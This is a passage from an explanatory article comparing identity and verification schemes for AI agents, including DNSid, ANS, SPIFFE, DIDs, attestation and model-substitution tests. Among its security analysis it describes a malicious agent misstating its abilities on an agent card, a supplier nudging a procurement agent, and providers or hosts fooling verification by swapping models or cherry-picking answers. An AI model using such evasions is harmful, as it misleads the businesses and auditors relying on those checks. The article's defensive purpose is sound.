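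Without DNSSEC, the later steps still offer some protection. The agent's key has to come from the agent's own domain name, and an attacker who has only interfered with Beacon's DNS answers should not have a web certificate for that name. An attacker who has taken over the domain can get one. A rival draft on identity anchored in DNSSEC, also in the IETF's archive, criticizes agent schemes that rely on web certificates and fetch keys from a website for this weakness. It proposes anchoring the key directly in signed DNS entries. DNSid optionally allows something similar, but its basic version is open to the same criticism.

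After a takeover, the attacker could create new keys and point the record to a new log. A verifier checking Acme's agent for the first time might see only one warning sign, a very short history. Beacon would be more likely to notice the change if it had kept the keys and log location from earlier invoices.

### Proving possession of the key

None of these five steps shows that the billing agent wrote this invoice. The record is public, so a fraudster can read it too. Beacon has checked that Acme has a billing agent, and it has reached a server under that agent's name, but the invoice may have come from somewhere else.

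The agent has to show that it can use the private key, which is called *proof of possession*. A *bearer token*, by contrast, grants access to anyone who presents it, like a cloakroom ticket, so someone who intercepts it can reuse it without knowing anything else. The shared API keys that many companies give their agents are bearer tokens. The access tokens of OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to a service, are also bearer tokens by default, according to the IETF's *EPOP* (2026), a draft on stolen tokens.

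The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* describes one remedy. The service ties the token to a public key when issuing it, and a program must prove that it has the matching private key to use the token. A stolen token is then useless by itself. So is a DNSid record or a web certificate, which is why Acme can safely publish both.

The DNSid draft lists answering challenges among the uses of the agent's key but does not specify the exchange. Another draft, *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)* (Nemethi, 2026), specifies one. (This AID is unrelated to the Agent Identity Document of Grigor and colleagues.) Its main purpose is to let a program that knows only a domain find the agent there. According to Agent Community's *Identity & PKA*, the program sends the server a fresh random number and checks the signed response using the public key in the agent's DNS record.

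Beacon could adapt this to its invoice. Over the connection it opened in step 3, it could send the billing agent a new random number and the hash of the invoice, and ask the agent to sign both together if it sent that invoice. A signature on the number alone would only show that the agent is running and has its key. Including the hash ties the signature to this invoice, just as a deployer has to sign an identifier and an output together to link them. Beacon would then pay if the signature matched the agent's public key, its other checks had passed and it owed Acme the money.

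### An auditor's check after the agent has gone

Suppose Acme issued the billing agent's certificate on 1 March and the agent signed Beacon's invoice on 14 March. The agent changed its key on 28 March, and Acme retired the agent in June. In November an auditor wants to know who was responsible for the invoice.

The agent no longer answers challenges, and its March key is not on Acme's website because Ihsanullah allows only the current key there. The auditor therefore has to rely on the log. The issuance event contains the agent's original public key, or a lasting reference to it, because nobody can check a signature with only a hash of the key. The auditor verifies both signatures on the event and the proof that it is in the log, then goes through the key changes in order, checking that the outgoing key signed each one. The log shows that the original key was in force on 14 March, so the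 auditor uses that key to check the signature on the invoice. The retirement in June does not invalidate what the agent signed before it, though a revocation would raise more questions.

If everything matches, the auditor knows that somebody with the agent's March key signed the invoice, but not when. A person who had kept the old key could have signed it in May and dated it 14 March. In the April version, the agent could record the hash of each piece of work in the log when it signed it, and the auditor would look for a matching entry with a plausible time. Ihsanullah removed that feature from the June version and left it to a possible companion specification. The draft still opens with the example of an agent that signs a financial report and shuts down, but the basic scheme now needs outside evidence to show when the agent signed. For the invoice, Beacon's record of when it arrived might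 be enough.

The auditor may also have difficulty connecting Acme's key to Acme. The auditor checks Acme's signature on the issuance event with a public key taken from the event itself, which shows only that the signer had the matching private key. In March, Beacon could compare this key with the one on acme-corp.example. By November, Acme may have sold the domain, replaced the key or deleted the DNS record that gave the log's location. Ihsanullah allows a deployment to check who controls the domain before accepting a record from a new registrant, but does not require this check. Beacon would make the auditor's job much easier by saving the DNS record, both public keys and the log proofs with the invoice.

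### What the draft leaves out

Version 01 of the draft is dated 29 June 2026 and expires on 31 December unless a new version replaces it. Ihsanullah intends it to become an internet standard, but in July it was still an individual draft. Identity Digital called DNSid an "identity standard" in the headline of its launch announcement, as reproduced by TechIntelPro. The company's 4 June release, carried by TMCnet (2026), more accurately describes DNSid as a framework that the company has submitted, with benefits that could follow "if adopted more broadly".

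The June version also lacks some features that a buyer might expect. Identity Digital advertises a record of transfers between owners, but the draft leaves transfers to future extensions, along with recovering from a lost key and replacing the responsible party's own key. The lack of key replacement could cause trouble quite soon, because step 4 requires Acme's current key to match the key in the issuance event. If Acme replaces its key after a theft, the check fails for every agent registered with the old one. Acme would have to issue new certificates, and the agents would start again with no history.

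DNSid deliberately leaves authorisation to other systems, along with proving what software an agent is running and monitoring its behaviour. A certificate could not replace monitoring, because the same model can respond differently to the same input, as Otsuka and colleagues point out. Participation in DNSid is voluntary, so if Beacon finds no record for an agent, it can't conclude that nobody is responsible for that agent.

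The most important exclusion, which Chan and colleagues also make, is whether the responsible party deserves trust. Ihsanullah leaves that judgement to the verifier, external registers and other credentials. Suppose a fraudster registers acme-billing.example, creates two keys, enters an issuance event in a log and sends Beacon an invoice through an agent. The record is complete, both signatures are valid, the status page lists the agent as active and the agent answers the challenge correctly. Beacon has confirmed that the owner of acme-billing.example is responsible for the agent that sent the invoice, but it still has to find out whether that owner is Acme.

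## Who vouches for the certificate?

The fraudster at acme-billing.example passed every DNSid check because only the responsible party has to vouch for a record. A signed statement is only as reliable as the checks the signer made before signing it. Other schemes use issuers who check more, or keep public records that make a false certificate easier to find. The fraudulent invoice is a useful test of each scheme.

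Many agents have no stronger credential than an *agent card*. In A2A, a protocol that Google launched in 2025 so that agents can negotiate and pass tasks to each other, the card is a file on the operator's website that lists the agent's name, skills and address. The operator writes the card and nobody checks it. The operator can sign it, but a signature only shows that nobody else has altered the card. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Trustwave, a security company, of how a malicious agent could win most of the tasks that other agents hand out by misstating its abilities on its card. Authentication doesn't catch this, because the agent isn't pretending to be anybody else.

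### The company that runs the agent

Acme knows best which programs it runs, so it can vouch for them itself. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for the workload identities described earlier, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Acme's administrator first writes a rule that assigns an identity, such as spiffe://acme-corp.example/billing-agent, to a program built from a particular code image and running under a particular account. A SPIRE component on each machine proves to Acme's central identity server which machine it is on, perhaps with a document signed by the cloud provider. When the billing program requests an identity, the component gets the program's details from the operating system. If they match the rule, the central server signs a certificate that lasts an hour by default.

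The program needs no stored password, and a thief who copies its key can use it only briefly. SPIFFE is also the most mature scheme here. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts much of the open-source software that runs data centres, gave it "graduated" status in 2022. SPIFFE identifies the machine and container, but Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that this doesn't establish which model weights are running. They propose a rival scheme, but describe SPIFFE as complementary to it.

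SPIFFE is much weaker when Acme deals with a stranger. It has no central register of names, so a fraudster could set up an identity server and name it acme-corp.example. Beacon would be safe only if it already had the real Acme's root key. In 2024 the IETF set up the WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group to carry workload identities between systems, using tokens that are useless without the matching key. This should help two companies that have agreed to accept each other's identities, but Beacon still has to decide whether to accept Acme's.

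Web Bot Auth is designed for websites and agents that have no prior relationship. Websites have usually recognised bots by network address and by the name a program gives itself, which anyone can copy. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, found that roughly 80% of the sites it tested let spoofed agents through, according to Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?*. Under Web Bot Auth, which engineers at Cloudflare proposed in 2025, an operator publishes its public keys in a file at a fixed address on its own website. Its agent signs each web request and includes the file's location, and the receiving site fetches the key and checks the signature. OpenAI began signing requests from ChatGPT's agent this way in 2025, and the IETF formed a working group on it the same year.

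The method requires few resources and no new institution. But the minimum signature covers only the name of the site the agent is visiting and a time limit, not the body of the request, so until it expires it has the same weakness as an identifier signed without the output. The operator can fix this by also signing a hash of the body. The fraudster can also publish keys on acme-billing.example as easily as Acme can on its own site, so websites need a way to decide which operators to admit. Cloudflare keeps a list for its customers, and since it sells bot-blocking services, it would gain if other companies came to depend on that list.

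### A registrar that checks the domain

The Agent Name Service (ANS) adds an outside party. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, call this party a registration authority and compare it to a notary. For Acme's billing agent, it would work like this:

1. Acme sends the authority the agent's domain name, a version number, at least one address where other programs can reach the agent, and a request for a certificate for the agent's public key.
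2. The authority gives Acme a random value to publish in the domain's DNS records or on its website. Finding the value there shows that Acme controls the domain.
3. The authority obtains a web certificate from a public certificate authority, or accepts one that Acme already has. It also obtains an identity certificate from a private certificate authority, which ties the agent's key to ans://v1.0.0.billing-agent.acme-corp.example.
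4. The authority signs a record of the registration and enters it in a public log.
5. Acme receives the certificates and publishes new DNS records, one of which leads to the log entry.

The identity certificate must come from a private authority because the rules for public web certificates don't allow this type of name. Verifiers therefore have to install the private authority's root key themselves, usually as part of the ANS software. Each change to the agent's software requires a new version number and a new certificate, but the domain stays the same. ANS combines a lasting name with a record of versions, which is close to what the payment company needed when Acme changed its agent's model.

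Verifiers choose how much to check. A "bronze" check covers only the web certificate, "silver" compares that certificate with a fingerprint in signed DNS records, and "gold" also verifies the log entry. The labels describe what the verifier checked, so Acme can't truthfully advertise its agent as "gold".

Jared Sine, GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, makes the best case for ANS. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, argues that DNS already gives businesses names that strangers can find and rely on, and can readily do the same for agents. Without a shared standard, he expects each large company to build an identity system that works best with its own partners. GoDaddy sells domain names and contributed to ANS, so it has an obvious interest in this argument. Still, ANS can use the existing network of registrars, which is an advantage over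 schemes that would have to build one.

ANS protects against look-alike names much less than expected. Courtney and colleagues open with the example of a payment agent that has to send $50,000 to a supplier and can't tell the supplier's agent from an impostor with a similar domain and a valid web certificate. But the minimum ANS registration proves no more about who owns the agent than that certificate does. An impostor who owned acme-billing.example could complete all five steps and would also get a permanent log entry.

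The original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), had the registration authority validate the legal entity behind each agent. Version 2 makes this optional. Acme can supply a web certificate whose issuer checked Acme's legal identity, or a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for organisations. These codes are public, so a fraudster could copy Acme's, and Courtney and colleagues leave checking organisations to a separate process. A cautious verifier could insist on such a check, but then almost all the protection would come from the check rather than the registration.

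Sine also says that ANS lets businesses verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. Courtney and colleagues claim only that it proves which version the operator declared and when, and they list proof of which software is running as future work. Sine adds that agents could confirm what other agents are authorised to do, but according to the Agent Name Service home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, applications make that decision.

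His most interesting example is a supplier that buys the procurement agent its customers use, keeps the software and domain, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's products. ANS might detect this if the domain passes to a new registrant, because a monitoring service watches the registration data and the authority must revoke the old registration when control changes. If the supplier instead buys the whole company that owns the agent, the registrant stays the same, and the public record need not change unless the new owner declares the purchase.

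ANS is further along than most of its rivals, but its status is easy to overstate. In EIN Presswire's *GoDaddy and HOL (Hashgraph Online) Propose Open Standards*, Scott Courtney, a GoDaddy vice president and the draft's lead author, says "ANS has been running in production since November 2025." GoDaddy announced its public registry only in February 2026, so the earlier service was probably narrower. TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?* quotes GoDaddy's promise of an "ANS-verified" badge to distinguish "vetted agents from potentially malicious ones". "Vetted" is far too strong if GoDaddy requires only the minimum in the draft.

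The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, took in ANS on 10 November 2026. The specification now consists of seven documents and has eleven supporting organisations, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026), a summary that GoDaddy reposted. The project still describes its specifications as drafts. At the IETF, the April version by Courtney and colleagues was an individual submission with no formal standing, set to expire on 15 October. In *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, Rudra (2026) mentions a follow-up draft from October. He also reports that people from GoDaddy hold three of the five initial seats on the steering committee, and that a cap on any one company's seats applies only after the first election.

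### Independent issuers

A *decentralised identifier* (DID) is a string that leads to a small file of public keys, the DID document. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's standards, approved the format in 2022. Each identifier uses a "method" that determines where the file is kept. The identifier did:web:acme-corp.example leads to a file on Acme's website, so it relies on DNS and web certificates again. Other methods calculate the identifier from a key or keep the file on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together.

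Ramil and colleagues argue that central registration suits agents badly, because agents can be copied and retired at machine speed across platforms that share no registrar. Anyone can create a DID without waiting for permission, including attackers, and they assume that registering valid DIDs has negligible cost for anyone. A DID shows only that its holder controls a key. Anything else about the holder has to come from *verifiable credentials*, another W3C format, in which an issuer signs statements about the holder.

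AgentDID, the scheme that Xu and colleagues propose, shows how much an issuer could check:

1. The agent's controller, which could be Acme, creates two key pairs. The administrative key can change the DID document, while the agent uses the operational key for everyday signatures.
2. The controller registers the DID on a blockchain and adds both public keys to its document.
3. The agent sends an issuer a signed list of claims about itself.
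4. The issuer checks who created the agent, using either a trusted register or a DID on a website whose domain ownership somebody has verified. It also gets a signed statement from the controller.
5. The issuer tests the agent's model, tools and abilities. An issuer with suitable qualifications checks any claims about legal compliance.
6. The issuer signs a credential for each claim that passes.

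This inspection is far more thorough than ANS requires. It could also produce a more useful credential, such as one recording that an auditor tested the agent's tools on a particular date. Xu and colleagues ran their system on an Ethereum test network, where delays were in the range of seconds and blockchain fees were less than a dollar.

Step 4 is less strict than it looks, though. An issuer that checks only the website would find a genuine DID on acme-billing.example and a genuine statement from its controller. To discover the fraud, it would need to check a company register or speak to Acme. Another issuer might make those checks, and both issuers' credentials would have valid signatures.

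The paper's full title calls the scheme "trustless", which is true only in the sense that no central provider hands out identities. Xu and colleagues' security proof assumes that controllers and issuers do their jobs correctly, and their verifier must check that every issuer is on its list of trusted issuers. Ramil and colleagues criticise an earlier scheme that relies on such issuers because an attacker who takes over an issuer can have it certify a swapped model, and nothing at run time would reveal the change.

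Commercial work on credentials is centred at the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry association. In March 2026, Vouched, a company that sells identity verification, gave DIF a framework called MCP-I. DIF's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announced the framework's new name, Know Your Agent Operating System, the following month. KYA-OS is a specification for identity and delegation, not an operating system, and in April a task force was still refining it and building prototypes.

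KYA-OS has three levels. Level 1 accepts existing kinds of login token, level 2 requires DIDs and credentials that an issuer can revoke, and level 3 adds management of the agent's whole lifecycle and records that nobody can alter. Level 1 makes adoption easier, but a verifier told only that an agent "supports KYA-OS" can't assume that it has a DID. The foundation's strongest argument is that companies could verify each other's agents without arranging anything beforehand. They could check a signature this way, but they would still need to have decided whether to trust the signer.

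### A register on a blockchain

In August 2025, people from the Ethereum Foundation, Google, the wallet company MetaMask and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase proposed ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard that removes the issuer almost entirely. An operator sends a transaction to a *smart contract*, a program that runs on the blockchain. The contract creates a numbered token for the agent, records the operator as its owner and stores a link to a file that describes the agent. A second contract collects feedback from the agent's customers, and a third lets outside validators record the results of checks on the agent's work.

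No company can refuse a registration or quietly delete one, and anyone can see when a token changes hands. This suits agents that trade across borders, where no single registrar has authority. It also suits wallet companies and exchanges, which earn money when agents transact on blockchains.

But the contract checks only that the transaction is valid and that the sender has paid the fee. The fraudster could register an agent called "Acme Billing" and link it to a file of false claims, and the blockchain would accurately record the registration. An operator can place a matching file on its domain to show that it controls the addresses it lists, but this is roughly the same evidence that ANS provides. Feedback and outside checks could add more evidence, but Beacon would have to know which customers were real and which validators were competent.

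| Scheme | Who is trusted | What somebody checks before issue | Who can issue falsely | What an outsider can audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent card | The operator | Nothing | Anyone with a website | The current card |
| SPIFFE | The company's administrators and identity server | That the machine and program fit the company's rules | The company, or anyone who takes over its server | Nothing, unless the company opens its records |
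| Web Bot Auth | The owner of the website | Nothing, as operators publish their own keys | Anyone with a domain, or a thief who takes over Acme's | The current keys |
| ANS | The registration authority, the private certificate authority and the log operator | Control of the domain; the organisation's identity is optional | Either authority | Every registration in the log |
| Credentials on DIDs | Each issuer on the verifier's list | Whatever that issuer chooses to check | Any listed issuer | The DID document, but usually not the credentials |
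| ERC-8004 | The contract's code and the computers that maintain the blockchain | Nothing beyond a valid, paid transaction | Anyone | Every registration, transfer and piece of feedback |

### When an issuer fails

The web has already had a severe failure of this kind. In summer 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that browsers trusted and that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. The intruder created at least 531 false web certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed in July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but didn't tell the public or the browser makers.

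The Google certificate was discovered in late August, when a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys it should expect for Google's sites, and DigiNotar's certificate didn't match. Other browsers gave no warning. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that about 300,000 network addresses, nearly all in Iran, had reached sites that used the false certificate. This suggests that somebody was reading people's email on a large scale.

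Google had never been a customer of DigiNotar, but browsers accepted any trusted authority's signature for any domain. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September. The removal also hurt customers whose certificates were legitimate. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the government's request to give Dutch public services time to replace theirs.

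Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs mentioned earlier, which the IETF published as an experimental specification in 2013. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that come without proof of logging. A log can't stop an authority from signing a false certificate, but it gives the victim a chance to see it. In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, whose staff had issued it, said it was an internal test.

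ANS borrows this defence. If a thief took over the private certificate authority and issued an identity certificate for Acme's billing agent, a verifier that checked only the certificate would accept it, but one that also checked the log would find no matching entry. If the thief also controlled the registration authority, the false registration would appear in the log, where Acme could find it if it checked. Acme could also search for names similar to its own and discover acme-billing.example, perhaps before the impostor sent an invoice.

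The web's logs work partly because different organisations run them, and Chrome requires proofs from more than one operator. In ANS, the same company may run both the registration authority and the log, and Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that their protections fail if the two operators collude. To address this, they mainly propose publishing the log's root hash regularly on a public ledger. Courtney says in the EIN Presswire release that this lets anyone audit the registry's history "without trusting a single operator".

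That is true of the history, since the operator couldn't later delete or backdate an entry without detection. But a dishonest operator could enter a false registration today, and the ledger would preserve its hash with an accurate timestamp. Courtney and colleagues' other remedy, letting one organisation register an agent and another log it, would help more against this attack, but it depends on a federation of operators, which is still future work.

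Credentials are harder to audit because issuers usually give them to the agent without publishing them, partly for privacy. If an attacker took over an issuer and had it certify a false Acme agent, Acme might never see the credential. Only the companies the agent approached would see it, and they would have no reason to doubt it. Issuers could log a hash of each credential, but Acme couldn't tell from a hash that the credential concerned Acme.

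### Who verifies the verifier?

Any verifier that relies on outside issuers eventually needs a *trust list*, which names the issuers it accepts and, ideally, the claims each may make. Browsers have such lists for certificate authorities. In the European Union, each member state publishes one for providers of legally recognised electronic signatures, and the European Commission publishes a list of those lists.

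Indicio, a Seattle company that sells credential software, argued in a September 2026 white paper that agents need both signed credentials and trust lists that software can read. In Indicio's example, as described by Biometric Update, a traveller's agent uses a credential and a trust list to check an airline's agent before booking a seat. The list would let the two agents trust each other at first contact. So far Indicio has demonstrated that an agent can verify a person's credential, but mutual checks between agents remain a goal.

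A list moves Beacon's problem to whoever maintains the list. This is an improvement, because a specialist can examine twenty issuers more carefully than every small business could. But somebody has to set the conditions for joining, pay for inspections and remove an issuer that fails. Courtney and colleagues expect ANS to have many registration authorities one day, with a federation registry that distributes the root keys of those that follow its rules. They propose a standards body to govern them, and leave the rules on fees, disputes and control of the root keys for later. Blockchains don't avoid the problem either, because people write the contracts. If a contract allows upgrades, whoever holds the upgrade key can change the rules for every agent in it.

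A longer list of issuers is more convenient but also riskier. Suppose, for illustration, that a list has 50 issuers, each can vouch for any company, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With five issuers it would be about 5%. The DigiNotar case showed that one weak issuer can endanger companies that have never dealt with it. Limiting what each issuer can vouch for would therefore help. A national company register, for instance, could be allowed to make statements only about companies it had registered.

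The most useful issuers for Beacon may be institutions that already check companies for other reasons. On the day Indicio published its paper, five American regulators, including the Treasury's financial-crime agency FinCEN, said that banks may accept verifiable credentials when checking customers' identities. The statement covers accepting credentials, but a bank could also issue them. Acme's bank has already checked the company's legal identity and could sign a statement that the holder of a certain account controls acme-corp.example. The fraudster would then have to deceive the bank or take over Acme's domain, and both are much harder than registering a similar name. State registers of agents would similarly rely on a government's word.

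Beacon doesn't need any of these issuers if it already knows Acme. The two companies can write the billing agent's domain and Acme's public key into their contract, and Beacon's software can refuse invoices from anywhere else. It would then reject an invoice from acme-billing.example even if it came with valid certificates.

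## Can it prove which model is running?

Beacon can know that an invoice came from Acme's billing agent without knowing what software wrote it. Acme could state in the certificate that the agent uses a particular model and set of instructions, but Acme's signature shows only that Acme made the statement.

Acme may not know whether the statement is true either. If it rents the model, it sends text to another company's servers and gets text back. That company could save money by answering with a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model services from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity.

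A full proof would have to cover the files that make up the agent, the machine that loads them and the agent's answers. Each needs a different kind of evidence.

### Where the files came from

A model that anyone can download is a set of large files, and its publisher can sign them. With Sigstore, an open-source signing project, the publisher doesn't have to guard a long-term key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, an authority issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, and a public log records the signature. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that signs models this way. It hashes every file, lists the hashes in one document and signs the document. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that the files are complete and that the expected account signed them.

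SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets rules for recording how a file was made. The service that builds a program records the source files it used and the hash of the finished program. Level 1 requires only that this record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and Level 3 also requires the service to prevent the programs it builds from accessing its signing key. Such a record could show that Acme's refund program was built from a particular version of its code, including the file with the $200 limit.

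The user has to trust the publisher, the build service and Sigstore's authority. Even then, as Grigor and colleagues point out, code signing can't guarantee that a later output came from the signed file, because it only ties the file to its publisher before anyone runs it. Acme could download a signed model, verify it, and then run a different one.

Developers also publish model cards, which describe a model's training data, intended use and test results. These are weaker evidence than a signed file. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card is a voluntary disclosure with no cryptographic link to the model a company actually runs.

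### What software the machine loaded

A processor can have a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. This area can provide signed evidence called an *attestation*. If Acme ran a downloadable model on such a machine, the payment company could check it in three steps.

**Measurement.** As each piece of software loads, the machine hashes it and combines the hash with a running total. In the toy rule from the lifecycle log, the new total is the remainder when 3 times the old total plus 5 times the new hash is divided by 101. In this example, the total starts at 0, and the hashes of the operating system, the server software and the model are 12, 7 and 45.

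Operating system: 3 × 0 + 5 × 12 = 60, which gives 60.

Server software: 3 × 60 + 5 × 7 = 215, which gives 13.

Model: 3 × 13 + 5 × 45 = 264, which gives 62.

If Acme changed the server software so that its hash was 8, the final total would be 77. In practice, the processor typically measures the first software to load, and that software measures the model. The agent's instructions are included only if somebody has programmed the software to measure them too.

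**Signed quote.** The payment company sends a new random number. The processor signs the total, 62, and this number with a key that the chip maker has certified. The signed text should also include the encrypted connection's public key, whose matching private key exists only inside the protected area. Otherwise Acme could show a quote from one machine and answer from another.

The payment company checks the chip maker's certificate and the signature, then compares the quote's value, 62, with the value it expects. The company can calculate the expected value itself if the server software is open source and the model is public. Otherwise, it has to get the value from someone it trusts. Without an expected value, the company can't tell from a valid quote what the machine is running.

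This protection causes a fairly small slowdown. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection. With 64 requests at once, output fell by just under 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. With a single request, it fell by about 15%. The delay before the first token rose by 9% to 16%. The largest models run across many chips, so their slowdown could be different.

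Attestation moves trust from the company that runs the agent to the chip maker, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Grigor and colleagues add that attackers have extracted keys from protected hardware. An operator has physical access to the machine, and one who extracted its keys could sign any measurement.

A quote also describes software, so it stays the same if a customer hijacks the agent through a message.

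### What produced the answer

Even a genuine quote doesn't show that a particular refund request came from the attested software. This matters most when a separate company, the host, runs the agent's program and calls a rented model for each decision. The host could rewrite the model's answer before passing it on. Grigor and colleagues cite cases of developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

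In VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), a scheme by Grigor and colleagues, the agent's identity document lists a method of proof for the model and for each tool. For each decision, the host uses these methods to collect a proof from each of these parts, and the verifier checks every proof and confirms that they are consistent. For example, the order status that the agent sent to the model must be the one that the order database returned. Grigor and colleagues show that the combined proof holds only against attackers that every part's method can withstand. If Acme's agent relies on a notary for the model and on protected hardware for the database, an attacker who breaks either one can forge a decision.

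For rented models they favour a *web proof*, which works as follows:

1. The host and an outside notary set up an encrypted connection to the model provider together, so that neither can complete it alone.
2. The host sends the request and reads the answer. The notary sees only encrypted text.
3. The notary signs a commitment, similar to a hash, to everything that passed over the connection.
4. The host shows the verifier the relevant parts of the exchange and hides the rest, such as its API key.
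5. The verifier checks the notary's signature, the provider's domain name and whether the host built the request as the agent's description requires.

The provider doesn't have to change anything. A less resource-intensive alternative is to send the traffic through a relay in protected hardware, but the relay then handles the unencrypted text. Grigor and colleagues timed both methods with a 500-byte request and a reply of about 1,000 bytes.

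| Model | Direct call | Hardware relay | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead of web proofs as typically less than three times the direct call. That is true of the first message, but by the 32nd, four of the five models exceeded that figure, and Mistral 3B took almost eight times as long. The delay grows because each request repeats the whole conversation, so summarising older messages would help.

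A few extra seconds are acceptable for rare and important decisions. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that used the relay for public market data and a notary for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each trading decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the relay handled both.

The verifier now has to trust the notary, because a host that colluded with the notary could forge a conversation. A proof also isn't guaranteed to be recent, so a host can reuse an old one. A host could also ask the model the same question ten times and reveal only the answer it preferred.

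More fundamentally, the scheme assumes the model provider is honest. A web proof can show that Anthropic's server answered a request for Claude Haiku 4.5, but not which weights the server used.

In principle, a *zero-knowledge proof* could replace this trust. It can show that a particular set of weights produced an answer, without revealing the weights. The obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites 803 seconds to produce one for Llama-2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, and about 4 seconds to check it.

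Running the model again takes much less computation. Language models choose each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a *seed*. If the provider shares the seed, a verifier with a trusted copy of the model can repeat the run and check whether the copy would have chosen the same tokens. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic stop the two runs from matching perfectly, so *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the tokens depart from the reference. The paper tests this on 4-bit quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. With 300 tokens or fewer, the method scored above 0.999 at telling quantized from genuine output, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The verifier needs enough hardware to run the reference copy, or has to trust someone else to run it.

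### Tests that need the provider's help

*SVIP*, by Sun and colleagues, describes a protocol for checking small computing firms that rent out spare capacity. A user might ask one of them for Llama-3.1-70B and receive answers from a model a tenth of the size. The protocol requires the firm to return about 4 kilobytes of extra data with each answer, calculated from the model's internal state as it reads the prompt. A platform trains a small network in advance to turn this data into a result that the user can predict. The network produces the predicted result only from the requested model's data, so a different result suggests that the firm used another model.

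At first, a dishonest computing firm could skip the model and calculate data that passed the check 99.9% of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore made the expected result depend on a secret that the platform gives to the user but not to the firm.

Tests of the protocol compared five requested models, with 13 to 70 billion parameters, against six substitutes with at most 7 billion. The protocol wrongly rejected 3.0% to 4.4% of genuine answers, depending on the model, and accepted at most 2.4% of answers from substitutes. Checking took less than a hundredth of a second. These are good results, but the substitutes were much smaller than the requested models, so the tests don't show how well the protocol would detect a closely related model.

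Sun and colleagues report that combining 30 answers reduces both kinds of error to below 1 in 100,000 if the firm cheats every time. A firm that cheated on one answer in ten would be harder to catch. It would pass about 87% of checks, compared with about 96% for an honest firm, so a simple majority rule would accept both.

The secrets also become easier to recover as an attacker collects more of them. Sun and colleagues recommend retraining the system after 200,000 secrets, which they estimate would cover 80 to 120 million requests. But an attacker who had collected 200,000 secrets could recover a new one in 12% to 40% of attempts, depending on the model. They consider this secure because the rate is below 50%, but that threshold seems too generous.

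A firm could perhaps cheat more simply by processing the prompt with the requested model and writing the answer with a cheaper one, because the extra data depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Users also have to trust the platform, which trains the test and hands out the secrets.

The issuer in Xu and colleagues' AgentDID scheme tests the agent before signing a credential. To check the model, it sends a new prompt and looks in the reply for a *watermark*, a statistical pattern that the model's developer builds into its text and that anyone can detect with public information. The issuer then sends a test query to each tool the agent claims to have, and runs standard tests of planning and tool use. The credential records the name and version of each test, the score and a link to the full report.

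Xu and colleagues measured the cost and speed of their system but give no error rate for the model check. The check also works only if the developer watermarks the model, and Cai and colleagues point out that several models could share a watermark. A dishonest agent could send the issuer's prompt to the genuine model and use another model for its customers.

AgentDID accounts for some later changes to an agent. Before each job, a verifier can ask the agent to summarise a new text, look up the date and hash the text with its tools. A correct reply shows that the tools work that day, but it doesn't identify the model, because any capable model with the same tools could complete these tasks.

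### Do providers serve the model they advertise?

Auditors can also test a provider without its help by sending ordinary requests and studying the replies. Asking a model what it is doesn't work well. When Cai and colleagues gave three open models a hidden instruction to claim to be Meta's Llama, the models often did. Without that instruction, their answers were usually right about the model family but almost never about the model's size or whether it was quantized.

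Statistical tests are better at telling different models apart than at finding a quantized copy of the right one. An earlier classifier recognised which model wrote a text about 98% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantized versions, and got about 50%, the same as guessing. Benchmark scores were little help either, since the quantized Llama-3-70B scored 77.8% on one general-knowledge test and the original scored 78.2%. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

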